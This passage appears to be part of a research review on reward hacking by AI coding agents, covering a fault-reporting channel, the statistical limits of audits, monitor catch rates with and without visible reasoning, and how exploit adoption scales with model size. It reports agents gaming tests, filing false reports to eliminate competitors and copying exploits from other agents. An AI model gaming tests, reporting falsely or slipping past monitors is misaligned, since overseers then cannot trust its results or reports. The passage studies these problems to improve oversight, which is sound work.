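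Gomez found no sign that agents misused the channel. Of 154 reports, 153 correctly identified the fault, and only two came from runs that also involved gaming. When given the policy and the tool, the model that reported most often also submitted a correct solution in 10 of the 24 runs in which it filed a report, so reporting was not simply a way to give up. But each agent worked alone and had nothing to gain from a false report. Gomez cites another experiment in which agents made false reports to eliminate their competitors.

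The instructions also told agents that reporting was always preferable to gaming the tests, so it is unclear how much the tool itself contributed. And the models did not train further with the channel in place, so the experiment cannot show whether they would have learned to exploit it.

### What finding no exploit can establish

If a designer checks 1,000 runs and finds no exploit, the true rate is probably below 0.3 per cent, provided that the check recognises every exploit, which few checks do. *Terminal Wrench* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to identify exploits in the records of coding agents. At a setting that wrongly flagged 5 per cent of honest runs, it caught 82 per cent of exploits when it could read the agents' reasoning, but only 44 per cent when it saw their actions and the results without the reasoning. With a check that catches 44 per cent, the same result would mean that the true rate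 is probably below about 0.7 per cent. Finding no exploits puts no limit on the rate of any kind that the check never recognises.

An agent also makes far more attempts in training than in most audits. Suppose it tries an exploit once in 10,000 attempts. An audit of 1,000 attempts has about a one in ten chance of including the exploit, while a training run of 100,000 attempts will almost certainly include it and may then reinforce it. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) therefore asks researchers to report how many independent runs they made, whether the agent could inspect the tests, how they decided what counted as an exploit, and whether the behaviour persisted after they closed the loophole.

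Wahi proves that, for any learner, removing policies cannot increase the largest gap between proxy and true reward among the remaining policies. But a learner may not have found the policy with the largest gap before a restriction, so the gap a designer measures can still grow afterward.

A restriction that passes every test with small models could still fail with a larger one, because copying an exploit takes skill. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, the small Qwen models almost never adopted the exploits they saw in other agents' programs, while several of the most capable models often did. Stronger learners do not necessarily game more, however. In *SpecBench*, stronger models had smaller gaps, probably because they were better at the real task.
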